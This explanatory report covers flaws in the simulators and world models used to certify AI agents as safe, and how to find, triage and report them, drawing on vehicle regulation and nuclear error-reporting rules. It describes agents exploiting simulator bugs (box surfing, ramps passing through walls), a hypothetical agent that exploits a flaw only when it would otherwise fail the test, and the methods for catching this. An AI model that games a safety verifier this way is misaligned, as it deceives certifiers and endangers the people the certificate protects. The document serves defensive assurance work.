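# Disclosing flaws in the world models used to certify AI systems as safe

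## World models in safety certification and how their flaws matter

A world model is a simulator or mathematical description that predicts what happens in an AI system's surroundings when the system acts. Engineers use world models when testing a system in the real world would be too dangerous or too slow. They run the system, or "agent", inside the model or prove theorems about how it would behave there. The result, called a certificate, is a proof, a bound on a probability, or test evidence that the agent meets a safety specification.

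A safety certificate based on a world model holds only relative to that model. The model may differ from reality, or its code may differ from its design. Any such difference is a flaw if it can change the certificate's conclusion. For example, a self-driving car that never hits a pedestrian in simulation may hit one on the street if the simulated pedestrians are more careful than real ones.

### The guaranteed-safe design

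*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper by seventeen authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It sets out in detail the three parts such a certificate needs. The world model predicts the effects of a given output from the agent. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier guarantees that the agent meets the specification in the world model, through a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The agent can be a black box, because the guarantee does not depend on how it was trained.

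Safety certification uses a world model because most of what people want from a safe system concerns outcomes. Without one, a verifier can check only relations between the system's inputs and outputs, such as "never command a speed above 50". Checking "never injure a pedestrian" requires predicting what the pedestrian will do next. In the paper's driving example, the world model is a set of scenarios with formal models of the car's other components, the road users around it, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. Monitors in the car check whether the model's assumptions still hold during a trip, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

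Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, by how much safety each approach would give if it worked. The right-hand column below adds where a flaw could occur at each level.

| Level | World model | Where a flaw could sit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the agent's construction | Inside the agent, with no separate object to correct |
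| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | In predictions that look plausible; only comparison with real events exposes it |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which testers check by asking whether it gives enough weight to specific human-made models | In a true hypothesis that receives too little weight |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | In a wrong or missing causal link that the auditors overlooked |
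| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | In the starting conditions, or in use outside the domain where the physics holds |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only in the specification or the proof |

Level 5 gives up predictions about particular surroundings, so it supports few interesting claims about outcomes. The authors expect a single system to mix levels, with its sensors modeled rigorously and its interactions with people modeled much less rigorously. They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and regard only levels 8 to 10 as providing strong guarantees. Much of the evidence that regulators and operators see consists of test results, which rank lower, and a flawed simulator can invalidate a test result as thoroughly as it can a proof.

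### What an error rate is worth

No world model is exact, so a guarantee has to allow for error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to do this in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that the agent keeps to its specification for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. The model is then right throughout with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the guarantee holds in reality with at least that probability. For *e* = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.905.

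So a proof that gives certainty inside the model supports about 90 per cent confidence outside it. Over 10,000 steps, that figure drops to 37 per cent, and keeping it at 99 per cent would require an error rate of about one in a million. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong prediction does not always lead to harm.

The derivation requires *e* to be an upper bound that holds at every step, along whatever path the agent takes. A test team can more easily measure an average, for example by comparing the simulator with recorded traffic and finding one mismatch in 10,000 steps. Suppose all the mismatches come from one arrangement of vehicles, rare in the recordings, in which the simulator fails to register collisions. An agent that scores well in that arrangement will drift towards it in training and may end up reaching it on every trip. The real chance that the guarantee holds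 could then be close to zero, while the formula still returns 0.905.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They suggest looking for "decision-critical" errors, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are feasible or which plan is safest. A small error in one cyclist's speed may be decision-critical because it makes an unsafe plan look like the best one, whereas a simulator could get every cloud wrong without affecting such a decision.

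*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, gives conditions under which a world model must rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from reality. The theorem applies to systems with finitely many states and actions, where the available policies include a region in which small adjustments are possible in every direction. In these systems, some pair is reversed unless the model ranks the policies exactly as reality does or one of the two rankings treats them all as equal. Apart from these exceptions, a model that misses some differences between policies must also reverse at least one. The result still holds if one considers only policies that are close to the best.

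The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that a training process will find it. The same paper also limits how large a reversal can be. If the worst-case error is 0.0001 for every state and action, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, then the total reward cannot exceed 1,000, and the paper's formula rules out any reversal greater than about 91, or roughly 9 per cent of the maximum. This is close to the 9.5 per cent that Dalrymple and colleagues' footnote would allow for. The simple formula is therefore sound when *e* is a true worst-case error, but misleading when *e* is an average.

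Agents can find flaws in a world model without help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-known 2020 case in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls in the MuJoCo physics engine. The first playground had no outer boundary, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. After several rounds of legitimate strategies using forts and ramps, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and vanish from the game.

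The agents found the bugs by trial and error, without being told about them. Each exploit counted as a success in the score, so a safety certificate based on that score would have counted it as one too. No certificate was at stake in this case, and the researchers could watch the exploits happen.

Learned simulators have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues also describe how, in 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and even put out fireballs that had begun to form, which is not possible in the real game.

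### Kinds of flaw

How to respond to a flaw depends heavily on its direction. A conservative flaw makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, and a non-conservative flaw makes it look safer. If simulated tyres grip worse than real ones, a car that stops in time in the simulator should also stop in time on the road, and the harm falls on developers whose sound designs fail the test. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the certificate may cover a car that cannot stop in time on the road.

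Dalrymple and colleagues want modellers to err deliberately on the conservative side where feasible. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they propose that the model include a set of behaviours each person might show, and that the verifier establish that the specification holds for all of them.

Whether a flaw is conservative also depends on the agent and the specification. If the surrounding drivers in a simulator brake harder than real drivers do, the flaw is conservative for an agent that follows other cars closely, because the car in front stops more abruptly than it would on a real road. The same flaw is non-conservative for an agent that cuts into narrow gaps, because the simulated driver behind always stops in time. Training makes the problem worse because it tends to turn up non-conservative flaws, since an agent gains nothing by visiting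 places where the model is too harsh.

Flaws also differ in origin. A coding error is a mismatch between the world model's code and its design, while a modelling error is a mismatch between the design and reality. The hide-and-seek playground seems to have had both. Its designers meant the walls to be solid, so when a ramp passed through one, the code had failed to follow the design. Box surfing required no malfunction, because the rules of the simulated world let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground.

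A reviewer can find a coding error in a world model by comparing the code with the design, and the maintainer (whoever can correct the model) can often patch it. Coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is reported privately and published after a fix or an agreed deadline, developed in software security for such bugs. Finding a modelling error requires comparing the model with measurements, and fixing it may require new data or new science.

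Learned simulators blur the distinction. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. Nobody specified how pedestrians in a learned simulator should walk, so a reviewer has no design to check the code against.

### Certification in 2026

Simulation is already part of the safety case for driverless cars. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, calls it one of three key pillars of its approach to "demonstrably safe AI". In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D environments. The model produces camera and lidar data together, and engineers can change a scene with a text prompt, a new road layout or a different driving input. Its main attraction is that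 it can simulate events the fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. But the rarer the event, the fewer recordings engineers have to check the simulation against.

A generative simulator of this sort is closest to level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. According to *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), developers build such models for prediction, but safety assurance needs explicit assumptions, causal relations and operating limits, which the models often don't include.

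The other two pillars are the Driver, the agent itself, and the Critic, an AI that evaluates its driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one foundation model powers all three, and the Driver is both trained and tested in the simulator. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can make components fail together. A blind spot in the foundation model could in principle affect the Driver, the simulator and the Critic at once.

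Waymo uses more than simulation to assess whether its cars are safe. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, although the foundation model also supplies signals for that check. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Peña (2026) said that twelve methodologies inform each deployment decision and that the evidence includes closed-course and real-world driving. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the twelve, in which Waymo predicts a collision rate from observed and counterfactually simulated collisions and compares it with a human benchmark. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations might "smooth over".

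A flaw in the simulator would therefore weaken Waymo's case without necessarily invalidating it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. UN and EU driving rules set their own conditions for simulation evidence.

Hopes for the more ambitious project, a proof for the whole system, have fallen somewhat. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which in early 2024 set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does. The second version of the programme's thesis, from May 2026, drops that aim. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper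 has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for formal modelling and proof, because AI had progressed faster than it expected.

Flaws in world models matter at least as much after this change of aim. Ammann observes that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Ammann also remarks that a proof is useful only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it. A regulator who suspects that the world model is flawed has little reason to act on even a perfect proof.

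### Whether any model can be accurate enough

Some critics think the approach is hopeless outside closed settings because the open world is too complex, and in places too chaotic, to model well enough to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

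They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where little is known. This helps with errors that modellers think to allow for, but it would not have helped with box surfing, which nobody had anticipated.

They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems less convincing, because a planner can correct itself on the way and only needs a model that is accurate along its intended path, whereas a verifier needs one that holds across everything the agent might do, in a form that people can audit.

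Their better reply is that the objection applies to every method of making AI safe, because every method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a person can find and report a wrong assumption, although this does not make a certificate true.

People who use a world model to check whether agents are safe need to know the model's flaws, or they will keep certifying unsafe agents. But if reports of those flaws end up in the agents' training data, the agents may learn about them too, and an agent that knows where the model is wrong can pass the check while still being dangerous.

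## Working out which certificates a flaw affects

A person who finds a flaw in a world model usually starts with one odd simulation run and no list of the certificates that depend on the model. The sensible first steps, in order, are to reproduce the flaw, find the versions of the model that contain it, list the certificates that used those versions, determine whether the flaw made the system look safer or less safe in each case, and test whether the agent enters the flawed region more often than chance would explain.

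### An invented case: the warehouse robot

In this invented example, a robot carries loads between racks on a lifting fork 2 cm thick. It is certified to have no more than one dangerous collision per million hours, meaning one hard enough to injure someone or bring down a rack. The evidence for the certificate is 3 million hours of simulated work in which the simulator recorded no dangerous collisions.

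A record of no collisions puts an upper limit on the true collision rate, but cannot show that the rate is zero. If the chance of a collision in any hour is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* hours without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more is about 3/*n*, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3 million hours without a collision, it gives an upper limit of one collision per million hours, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule assumes that the hours are independent, that they resemble the robot's real work, and that the simulator would have recorded any collision that occurred.

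The flaw makes the last assumption false. The simulator moves objects in steps of 10 milliseconds and checks for contact only at the end of each step. It treats thin objects, such as a safety gate or the side panel of a rack, as surfaces with no thickness. At a relative speed of 2 m/s, the fork moves 2 cm per step, equal to its thickness. At higher speeds, it can be in front of a panel at one check and completely behind it at the next, so the simulator records no contact.

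### Reproducing the flaw and dating it

The finder reduces the scene to a fork and a panel and drives the fork at the panel at a range of speeds, shifting the starting point slightly each time. At *v* metres per second, the fork touches the panel for 0.02/*v* seconds. If the step length is the cause, a check should fall within that contact with probability 2/*v* at speeds above 2 m/s, and always at lower speeds. The simulator should therefore miss no contacts at 1.9 m/s, a third of them at 3 m/s and half at 4 m/s. Halving the step to 5 milliseconds should raise the threshold from 2 to 4 m/s. If the results match these predictions, the finder has the cause of the flaw and a test for it that runs in seconds.

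If a bug lets solid objects pass through each other in the world model, nobody needs to measure anything in a real warehouse to confirm it. A modelling error takes longer to confirm, because an outsider may have no way to get the real-world measurements.

The finder then runs the small test on progressively older versions of the simulator until the test passes. The version number alone is not enough to identify the affected certificates, because the step length is often a setting. Two certificates can depend on the same release but use different step lengths, such as 10 milliseconds and 1 millisecond. With 1-millisecond steps, the threshold is 20 m/s, far above the speed of any warehouse robot.

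### Listing the certificates and the direction of the error

For each certificate that used an affected version and setting, the finder has to work out whether the agent could reach the flawed region. This is easy to get wrong because other machines can bring the agent into that region. A cleaning robot with a top speed of 1 m/s may look unaffected, but it can meet a delivery robot coming the other way at 1.5 m/s with its fork lowered, which gives a closing speed of up to 2.5 m/s.

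The direction of the error also has to be worked out for each certificate. Missed contacts can only lower the collision count, so for the collision certificate the flaw is non-conservative, meaning it makes the robot look safer than it is. But suppose the company has a second certificate that limits how often the robot drops its load. When a check does catch a fast-moving fork, the fork is already deep inside the panel, and many simulators then push the two objects apart with more force than real materials would. As a result, loads fall off in simulation that would have stayed on in reality, so the same 10-millisecond step makes the robot look worse than it is for the second certificate.

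If the finder can't work out the direction, it is safer to treat the flaw as non-conservative until someone shows otherwise.

### How far the certified figure can move

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the simulated hours, or 15,000 of them, contain relative speeds above 2 m/s. It would be wrong to correct for the flaw by simply discarding those hours, because the robot will still encounter such speeds in the real warehouse and the remaining evidence covers only slower hours. Applying the rule of three to the other 2,985,000 hours would give 1.005 collisions per million hours, barely above the 1 per million that the full set gives.

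The cautious approach is to disregard the simulation's results for the fast hours. If at most one collision is counted per hour, the rate in those hours could be as high as one per hour. The overall worst case is then 0.005 × 1, plus about one in a million from the slow hours, or roughly 0.005 per hour, which is 5,000 times the certified figure. The simulation gives no grounds for ruling out a crash in every fast hour, though nobody would expect that to happen.

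The cautious approach discards some useful evidence, because the simulator still catches many fast contacts. If 4 m/s is the highest relative speed the robot can reach, and contacts fall at random moments between checks, the simulator would have recorded at least half of all collisions. Zero recorded collisions in 3 million hours would then be at least as strong evidence as zero in 1.5 million hours of perfect recording. The bound becomes two per million hours, only double the certified figure.

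So the true bound is between 2 and 5,000 times the certified figure, and most of the gap comes from the assumption that timing is random. An agent that adjusts its position at every step can break that assumption. At 4 m/s the fork moves 4 cm between checks and needs only 2 cm to clear the panel, so the agent has a 2 cm margin for positioning the fork just short of the panel at one check and just past it at the next.

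Training could also raise the share of fast hours. The table compares the original 0.5 per cent with a share of 20 per cent.

| | 0.5% of hours are fast | 20% of hours are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fast hours among the 3 million | 15,000 | 600,000 |
| Worst case if fast hours carry no evidence | 0.005 per hour (5,000 times the certified figure) | 0.2 per hour (200,000 times) |
| Bound if contacts fall at random moments | 2 per million hours | 2 per million hours |
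| Hidden collisions that would add one per million hours overall | 1 in 5,000 fast hours | 1 in 200,000 fast hours |

The random-timing bound does not change with the share of fast hours, but a fortyfold rise makes it harder to believe. Such a rise suggests that the agent is earning reward from something in the fast region.

### Testing whether the agent exploits the flaw

The reward might have an innocent source, since an agent may speed up only because fast robots deliver more loads. Or the agent may have learned that the quickest route to a rack goes through the safety gate.

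The most direct test is to recount the collisions. If the company kept the fork's position at every step, an engineer can draw a line between consecutive positions and check whether it crosses a panel. This finds the missed collisions without running the simulator again. If there are none in the fast hours, the original evidence and the certificate both stand. If there are 30, the best estimate of the rate is 10 per million hours, which replaces the worst case.

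The recount also tests whether the timing of collisions is random. If it were, even at 4 m/s the simulator would record about one collision for every one it missed, but it recorded none in the certification runs. With random timing, the chance of missing ten collisions and recording none is less than one in a thousand, and for 30 it is about one in a billion. So even ten missed collisions are good evidence that training, or the company's choice of which agent to submit, has favoured behaviour that the simulator misses.

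Where the company kept only totals, engineers have to infer exploitation from behaviour. They can run a simple scripted controller on the same orders in the same warehouse and compare its share of fast hours with the agent's. If the controller's share is 0.5 per cent and the agent's is 20 per cent, 1,000 hours of each is plenty, since the controller would have about 5 fast hours and the agent about 200. A smaller difference, such as 0.7 per cent against 0.5 per cent, takes about 23,000 hours of each to detect, and more if many of the hours share a warehouse layout and so are not independent.

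This comparison shows that the agent favours the fast region, but not why. To find out, engineers can retrain a copy of the agent with 5-millisecond steps. The flaw then begins at 4 m/s, which the robot can't reach, while the reward for fast delivery stays the same. If the share of fast hours falls back towards 0.5 per cent, the agent favoured the region because of the flaw. If it stays near 20 per cent, the reason was probably the reward for fast delivery.

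An agent that knew of the flaw in advance would be harder to catch by comparing shares of fast hours. It could choose to use the flaw only when a contact would otherwise fail the test, so its share might never rise above the controller's. The recount would still work, because the crossing remains in the recorded positions.

### What the road-vehicle rules require manufacturers to keep

An outside finder can do little of this without the company's records. For driverless road vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) specifies which records a manufacturer must have. The regulation covers only passenger and goods vehicles, so it would not apply to the warehouse robot, but it closely follows the same steps.

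The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation toolchain used to produce certification data, and must be able to trace that data to the version and set-up that produced it. It must describe the changes in each release. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer must be able to rerun it with identical results, which a finder needs to reproduce a flaw. The manufacturer must also explain how its assumptions limit the toolchain and where uncertainty enters.

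For code verification, the regulation requires tests showing that no numerical or logical flaws affect the models, and a search of the input range wide enough to find combinations that produce unrealistic behaviour. The manufacturer must also estimate numerical errors and keep them small enough not to affect validation. The regulation gives discretisation error as an example, and the robot's 10-millisecond step is an error of that kind. A company that followed these rules would have had a good chance of finding the flaw before certification. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook", which it maintains for as long as it uses the toolchain and which the approval authority may audit.

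The storage rule covers toolchain versions that produced certification data, so a manufacturer may discard a version that it used only to train the agent, even though training is when an agent learns to exploit a flaw. The regulation also allows manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, so a flaw that one assessment missed can affect later approvals.

Approval cannot depend on simulation alone, and authorities must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. These tests only partly limit the damage from a flawed simulator. The lane-keeping test, for instance, must last at least five minutes. Track tests of that length can expose a gross fault, but they reveal almost nothing about a collision that happens once in a million hours.

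UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved newer rules in June 2026 that require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria". The rules also require audited safety management and continuous monitoring after deployment. According to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. This puts more weight on the manufacturer's own records.

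In May 2026 experts noticed that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of a working paper on records, and they revised the drafts to restore it. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the paper as a proposal from OICA, the international association of car makers, to clarify the requirements for retaining simulation-validation data. In June a further proposal dealt with the parallel "global technical regulation", a companion text under a separate treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that it added a requirement for manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's scope and limitations.

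The main UN regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

### Whether anyone must report a simulator error

A manufacturer may discover after approval that its simulator was wrong, before any vehicle has crashed. The European Commission's 2022 regulation has no rule written for this case. Its reporting duties concern "occurrences", which it defines as safety-related situations involving a vehicle with an automated driving system. There are three deadlines:

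- **Without delay:** the manufacturer notifies the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission of safety-critical occurrences, such as a collision in which someone needs medical assistance.
- **Within one month:** it reports to the same bodies on certain occurrences that it needs to remedy. These include cases where it has modified the system to deal with a newly identified and significant safety issue involving an unreasonable risk.
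- **Every year:** it reports to the authority that granted the approval. It must demonstrate that it has detected no inconsistencies with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale, and that it has dealt with any significant safety issues discovered since.

A simulator error fits these categories poorly, because an occurrence has to involve a vehicle and this error is in the manufacturer's test software. A strict authority might still read the definition of a non-critical occurrence broadly, since it includes a "defect, fault or other circumstance" that may have influenced safety. The yearly report is a better fit, because a manufacturer can hardly vouch for consistency with an assessment it knows is wrong. But waiting for that report could leave the authority uninformed for most of a year.

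Two other provisions come close to requiring the manufacturer to report the error itself, but neither clearly does. One requires it to have processes for managing safety-relevant gaps that appear after vehicles are registered, and the other requires it to tell the authority about changes that affect its safety-management certificate. Separately, the general type-approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, obliges manufacturers to act and to inform authorities when a vehicle does not conform to the rules or presents a serious risk.

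The best reading of the regulation is that a manufacturer has no express duty to report a simulator error promptly, but must report a dangerous vehicle that the error had concealed. The duty may therefore depend on the result of the manufacturer's own triage. Failing to report would be hard to defend if the recount showed ten times the certified collision rate, but a manufacturer that never does the recount may never learn that it has anything to report. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for prompt reporting, as US nuclear rules do for errors in safety calculations. It also doesn't require an outsider who finds an error to report it.

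*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but did not change the parts on simulator credibility and in-service reporting. It extended the safety-management requirements to any organisation involved in developing the driving system, which arguably includes a company that supplies the simulator. But the requirement about gaps that appear after registration does not extend to suppliers.

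The UN rules seem to have the same gap. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report "critical and significant occurrences" but lists no separate duty to report errors in a simulator. There is still time to add one, since GlobalAutoRegs records show that in October 2026 the Commission submitted candidate amendments on safety management and reporting, along with a paper on unresolved issues in the credibility and testing rules.

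### Where triage breaks down

The steps above assume that someone kept the right versions. The warehouse company, which the road rules do not cover, may have overwritten its simulator every month. If so, the finder can test only the versions that survive. If the oldest of these contains the flaw, it is safer to assume that every earlier version did too, and that every certificate based on them is suspect.

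Companies often make private, modified copies of an open-source simulator, known as forks. A fork may have inherited the 10-millisecond step, shortened it, or removed some other check that made the step harmless. The maintainer of the original can't know, because it has no list of who copied the code. An authority can use the EU's records to trace a certificate to a simulator version, but a finder can't use them to trace a flawed version to the certificates based on it. The EU approval certificate comes with a list of documents that "can be obtained upon request", but a finder would first have to know which approvals to ask about.

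Learned world models are the hardest case. The robot's flaw has a threshold of 2 m/s and a setting that controls it. If a neural network had learned to predict that forks pass through gates, the error would be spread across millions of weights rather than located in a line of code. The finder could collect scenes where the prediction is wrong, but could not state where the flawed region ends. Retraining might fix the error in those scenes and leave it in others, so a clean result on one version is little evidence about the next. Japan has raised a similar concern about the agents themselves. In a paper submitted to the UN working group in October, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, it warned that when a driving system consists of a single AI model, it is difficult to reproduce the system's results or diagnose it after an accident.

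Without a boundary, nobody can measure the share of hours that the flaw affects, and the risk calculation depends on that share. Sampling is a poor substitute. Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen certification hours against reality and find no error. By the rule of three, up to 1 per cent of all hours could still contain one. If those hours provide no evidence of safety, the worst case is 0.01 collisions per hour, or 10,000 times the certified figure. To lower that to one collision per million hours by sampling, reviewers would have to check 3 million hours, as many as the company simulated.

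## Telling the people who rely on a certificate

Once the finder knows which certificates a flaw affects, the regulators, operators, insurers and customers who act on those certificates need to hear about it. European driving rules set no clear deadline for telling them about a simulator error, but US nuclear rules do, and nuclear operators have filed such reports for decades. These operators use computer simulations to show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel cool enough if a reactor's largest pipe broke, because nobody can test this by breaking the pipe while the reactor runs.

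### The 50-degree rule

The main rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.46), covers accidents in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. The simulation must show that the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, would not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) at its hottest point. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Safety Temperature Calculations*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the metal's reaction with steam begins to add heat at about 1,800 °F and adds much more above 2,200 °F.

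The rule calls the simulation an "evaluation model". The term includes the computer programs, the assumptions inside them, the input values and the procedures for handling data, so a mistyped formula and a missing physical effect both count as errors. An operator who learns of an error has up to four things to do:

1. Estimate how far the error moves the peak cladding temperature in the worst of the simulated accidents.
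2. Report every error that affects the temperature calculation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least once a year.
3. Report within 30 days if the error is "significant", and propose a schedule for repeating the analysis or taking other action. An error is significant if it moves the temperature by more than 50 °F. It is also significant if the changes and errors since the last accepted model add up to more than 50 °F, with each counted as a positive number.
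4. If the corrected result no longer meets the 2,200 °F limit, notify the NRC of a reportable event and propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

The NRC can also restrict a reactor's operation if the calculations do not meet the rule's standards. A company that holds approval for a reactor design must send its error reports to the NRC and to every operator that relies on the design.

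At the 50 °F threshold, the model has changed enough for the regulator to look at it again, but the plant is not necessarily in danger. A plant with a calculated peak of 1,600 °F could have a dozen errors of that size and still meet the limit.

### Why opposite errors do not cancel

Suppose engineers find one error that adds 40 °F and another that removes 40 °F. The net change is zero, but the absolute values add up to 80 °F, so the operator must report within 30 days. The regulation doesn't explain this way of counting, but a good reason for it is that each figure is an estimate. If each could be wrong by 20 °F, the true net change could be anywhere from −40 to +40 °F.

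*30-Day Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46* (Culp, 2012), for example, describes two changes that the fuel vendor, AREVA, had identified to the model used for Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina. Correcting a mathematical error lowered the calculated peak temperature by 80 °F, and adding a structure above the core that the model had left out raised it by 80 °F. Culp entered the sum of the absolute changes as 0 °F, although it was 160 °F, and planned no new analysis because the result had not changed.

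The NRC asked for the calculations behind the two figures and asked why Duke had given no schedule for reanalysis. Miller (2013), in *Response to NRC RAI regarding 10 CFR 50.46 Notification of Change*, enclosed AREVA's answers and a second round of questions. For one plant layout, AREVA had calculated that the missing structure added at most 26.2 °F, and had then assigned a generic 80 °F to be safe. The rounding was cautious, but the reported zero was the difference between two generic allowances. The NRC also asked whether AREVA had studied the right part of the core. AREVA had assumed that power peaked about 2.5 feet up, but the mathematical error might have mattered more at a higher point, where the two errors might not have cancelled.

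The two ways of counting differed much more at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. Myers (2001), in *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models*, listed changes for a large pipe break at Unit 1 with a net effect of +80 °F but an absolute sum of 388 °F. Because the total was already over 50 °F, even a small new error required a report within 30 days. The error that prompted this letter added only 6 °F, which brought the calculated peak temperature to 2,167 °F, 33 °F below the limit. The list of older changes gives no figures for those that a reanalysis had already incorporated, so re-verification removes them from the count.

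A similar rule could work for AI certificates if it counted how many times each flaw doubles or halves the collision rate, because errors in that rate tend to multiply rather than add. If one flaw halves the recorded collisions and another doubles them, the certified rate stays the same, but each flaw counts as one, for a total of two. A rule that required a report whenever the total exceeded one would cover both flaws.

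### Errors in the filings

In 1999, operators reported two errors in LOCBART, a program that calculates how the hottest fuel rods heat up. The errors were in its treatment of heat transfer and of the metal's reaction with steam. Myers (2000), in *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models*, reported two more, and the 2001 letter reported a fifth. At Beaver Valley Unit 1, the five errors changed the calculated peak temperature by +15, +72, +9, −12 and +6 °F.

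The same errors had different effects at different plants. *Salem Loss of Coolant Accident Peak Cladding Temperature Margin Tracking* (Desanctis, 2020) gives a year-by-year tally for the Salem plant in New Jersey. The two errors of 1999, together with a mistake in pipe data, lowered the peak cladding temperature at Salem by 12 °F. At Beaver Valley Unit 1, the two errors alone raised it by 87 °F. The pipe data may explain part of the difference, but a maintainer clearly can't give one figure for a flaw that holds for every certificate, so each operator needs an estimate for its own plant.

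Lochbaum cites two other cases to argue that errors on the unsafe side are common, and the filings largely support his figures. In December 1994 Salem reported three errors of +85, −6 and +30 °F, which together had understated the peak temperature by 109 °F. The corrected peak was 1,660 °F. At Oconee, a wrong assumption about how power is distributed along the fuel had understated the peak by 225 °F, and the corrected peak was 1,686 °F. Lochbaum dates the Oconee report to March 2012, but Culp's letter of that month traces the error to a report from August 2010.

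A more serious error concerned the fuel. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so it runs hotter inside and holds more heat when an accident begins, but several older programs ignored this. In 2012 the NRC asked Duke to estimate the effect at its McGuire and Catawba plants. Annacone (2013), in *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46*, estimates that it added 15 °F in the phase of the accident that set the plants' official peak temperature and 114 °F in another phase. Using a newer fuel program lowered the estimated peak by 75 °F. For McGuire, where a power increase added 16 °F, Annacone reported both the net change of −44 °F and the sum of the absolute changes, 106 °F.

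The effect at Oconee was much larger. According to Kapopoulos (2014), in *30-Day Report for Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3*, AREVA had examined the problem in 2009, after an NRC notice, and concluded that cautious assumptions elsewhere made up for it. The estimate therefore went uncorrected until new studies in 2014 reversed that conclusion. The correction raised the estimated peak by 428 °F, from 1,852 to 2,280 °F, which was above the limit.

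At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the corrected figure was 2,513 °F, which is 313 °F over the limit. Lochbaum objects that the NRC took no action against the owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, for exceeding the limit. The company had already stated in its event report that it had followed the vendor's recommended precautions since 23 October 2014, and that the error therefore did not affect current operation or public safety. This does not cover the period before that date, when the plant's permitted limits depended on the wrong calculation.

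Still, a company that expects a fine for every error has less reason to look for errors. A regulator can reduce that problem by penalising late reports rather than errors, as the NRC did in 2023 with the software company Ansys.

### What the public can read

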